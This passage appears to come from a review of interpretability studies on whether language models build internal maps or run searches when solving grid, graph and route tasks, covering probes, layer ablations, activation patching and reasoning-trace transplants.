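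Earlier researchers tried to change such connections along directions found by probes, and failed. Spies and colleagues suggest an explanation based on one of their models, which used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one shared by all the semicolons. An edit along a single probe direction would have disturbed both features. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no effect on the model's output.

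The models also handled more connections at once when the researchers switched on the features directly than when the prompt listed the same connections. So when a model fails on a long list of streets, the problem may be in reading the list rather than in using the map.

### What random walks teach

Qin's and Spies's models mostly stored links. Baumgartner and colleagues found something closer to a layout in a small model. They trained versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, only on walks through 4 by 4 grids. Each square had a random two-letter name, and the names changed with every training sequence, so the models could not store a map of any one grid in their weights.

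The first model, which the researchers call the foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps, written in the form "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The second read a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once and learned to give a shortest path between two of them. The third was a copy of the second, trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as its descriptions of the grid.

Probes could read a square's coordinates from the foraging model's vectors, with R² rising from 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.93 in layer 8. The vectors for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, like the axes of a map. The names changed from grid to grid, so the probes could not have memorized where each name belonged.

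To test at which layer the model stopped needing the written directions, the researchers asked it to complete loops. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next square must be aa. The walk has never gone from dd to aa, so the model cannot copy the answer. They set the vectors for all the earlier directions to zero at the start of a chosen layer, keeping the square names and the final direction.

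For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when the researchers removed the directions in the early layers and jumped to 100 percent when they waited until layer 8. By then, the model had moved whatever it needed into other vectors. For two-move loops, which go back and forth, accuracy was 65 percent with removal at layer 1 and 100 percent at layer 2. For these, the model needed only a rule for reversing the last move.

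The researchers also copied layer 1's attention output for a direction from one walk into another walk with a different direction. In 97.4 percent of trials, the model moved in the copied direction from its current square. In 2.2 percent, it named the square that came next in the original walk. Layer 1 therefore mostly passed on an instruction such as "go north" that worked anywhere on the grid.

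The shortest-path models depended on the written directions into later layers. When the researchers removed the directions at later and later layers, accuracy recovered gradually. The second model was perfect on the kind of problem it had trained on but solved only 3.6 percent of straight paths from one edge of a 5 by 5 grid to the other. Further training on random walks made the third model more flexible, with an average accuracy of 42.2 percent on 5 by 5 grids. It still relied on the directions.

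Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration leads to a map, while training on shortest paths leads to a procedure tied to the directions. Some of this difference may come from the task, because the foraging model had to name one square after a loop and the other two had to produce a shortest path. The researchers also did not change the decoded coordinates to see whether the answers changed with them. A layout is a good explanation for the jump at layer 8, since the coordinates are clearest there, but a set of links labelled with directions could also survive the removal of the original words.

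The foraging model's layout was probably so clear because the model was trained only on a million grids with the same geometry. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports much weaker spatial codes in general language models, with R² peaking at 0.37 to 0.40 on two kinds of task. Patching the middle layers changed the models' answers, so the codes had some effect, but the models did not use a single spatial code across tasks.

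### Looking for a search algorithm

Researchers have also looked for step-by-step search inside models. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) proposed AlgEval, a programme for identifying the algorithms that language models use. Their case study used a prompt from CogEval, whose lead author, Momennejad, is also part of the group. The prompt describes a lobby and rooms that form a tree two steps deep. Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether a path led to the goal, answering only "yes" or "no".

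They hypothesized that the model might carry out breadth-first or depth-first search, one step per layer. If so, the places receiving the most attention, or the pairs with the most similar vectors, should follow the order of the search from layer to layer.

The final token attended more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong path in 14 of the 32 layers, and less in only three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and the final token's attention shifted to the correct response around layer 19.

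In the second analysis, Eberle and colleagues treated the two rooms with the most similar vectors in each layer as the connection the model was examining. They compared this series of connections with every order that breadth-first or depth-first search could produce. On average, only 18 percent of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right sequence, and 24 percent matched depth-first search. The vectors also changed smoothly between layers, with no clear sign of separate steps. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

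In a conference abstract on the study, *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) conclude that the results support neither an accurate internal map nor a step-by-step search. They suggest that the model instead gradually shifts its attention towards the correct path.

There is reasonable evidence against those two search orders, but only weak evidence against search in general. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues found is a search, but it would match neither order because it extends routes from every place at once. Two rooms could also have similar vectors because they have similar roles in the tree, rather than because the model is examining the connection between them.

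The evidence against a map is even weaker, because Eberle and colleagues did not change any internal states. Qin and colleagues did, in models including Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the models that could do the task generally relied on stored links. The tasks differed, but an intervention that changes answers in a predicted way should count for more than a failure to find a map in attention patterns.

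### Reasoning models on a grid

None of these experiments tested a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Qin and colleagues point out that written reasoning would blur the distinction between building a map and using it. The tokens a model writes have their own vectors, so the model could add to its map or reorganise it during a search.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model didn't need to remember anything. The researchers trained a probe to classify each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

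The resulting maps were imprecise. On 15 by 15 grids, the probe placed the agent and goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Overall accuracy was about 75 percent just before the model began reasoning and 60 percent just after it finished. On 11 by 11 grids, a simpler, linear probe was 39.1 percent accurate, compared with 75.7 percent for the main probe, so the information was not stored in an easily readable form.

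Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one. A model that relied only on the decoded map should have done better on that map than on the real grid. Either the probe missed detail that the model had, or the model also used the grid in the prompt.

When Arghal and colleagues patched in internal states from a grid with the agent or goal moved, the model's choice of move changed only if they patched every layer at once. The effect also depended on where they patched (the grid's tokens or the last token before the move). Replacing every layer's vectors for the grid is close to replacing the grid in the prompt, so this result is as consistent with search over the text as with an internal map.

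*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model on a 9 by 9 grid where it had to fetch a key and open a door. Before the model reasoned, a probe found the agent's exact square 34.8 percent of the time and came within one step 95.5 percent of the time. After it reasoned, those figures fell to 13.1 and 60.8 percent. The model may have replaced information about where it was with information about what to do next.

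The researchers then tested the written reasoning, which the studies of A* traces had not done. They took the start of the reasoning from one decision, put it after the prompt for another, and made the model choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave a 60 to 67 percent probability to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 13 to 17 percent to the move that matched the prompt. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth.

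The text therefore affected the move, but not necessarily because it contained a search, since adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct could also change its preferred move. In the cases the researchers analysed, the added sentence changed the preferred move every time if the model had given the move it would eventually make a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. The preferred move also typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the choice needed less reasoning than the number of tokens suggested.

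Changing the vectors directly had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where they could predict how decided the model was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. Replacing all the vectors at those tokens, in the layer where this worked best, produced the intended move in 20.8 percent. The researchers note that the model might still use the information. Their edits targeted the choice of move, not the agent's position, so they did not test whether the model used a map.

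Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *AlgoTrace*, had more success at changing what a model writes. They tested Phi-4 on tasks that included finding routes through graphs. They sorted the vectors it computed during written reasoning into 50 clusters and matched the clusters with steps in the text, such as finding the nearest place. Adding a vector derived from a cluster could make the corresponding step appear more often in the model's reasoning. This gives some evidence about what drives the steps of a written search, but it doesn't show whether the model takes the graph's connections from the text or from an internal record.

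All of these studies used open models with no more than about 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot read or change the internal states of most frontier models. The structures they tested were also small: three people, a two-step tree, or grids of at most 15 by 15 squares. Researchers have little evidence about the internal states of models like GPT-5.5, which can write thousands of tokens while solving a maze. GPT-5.5's text shows a grid and a search, but researchers have not established whether later steps use the written grid, an internal record of it, or both.
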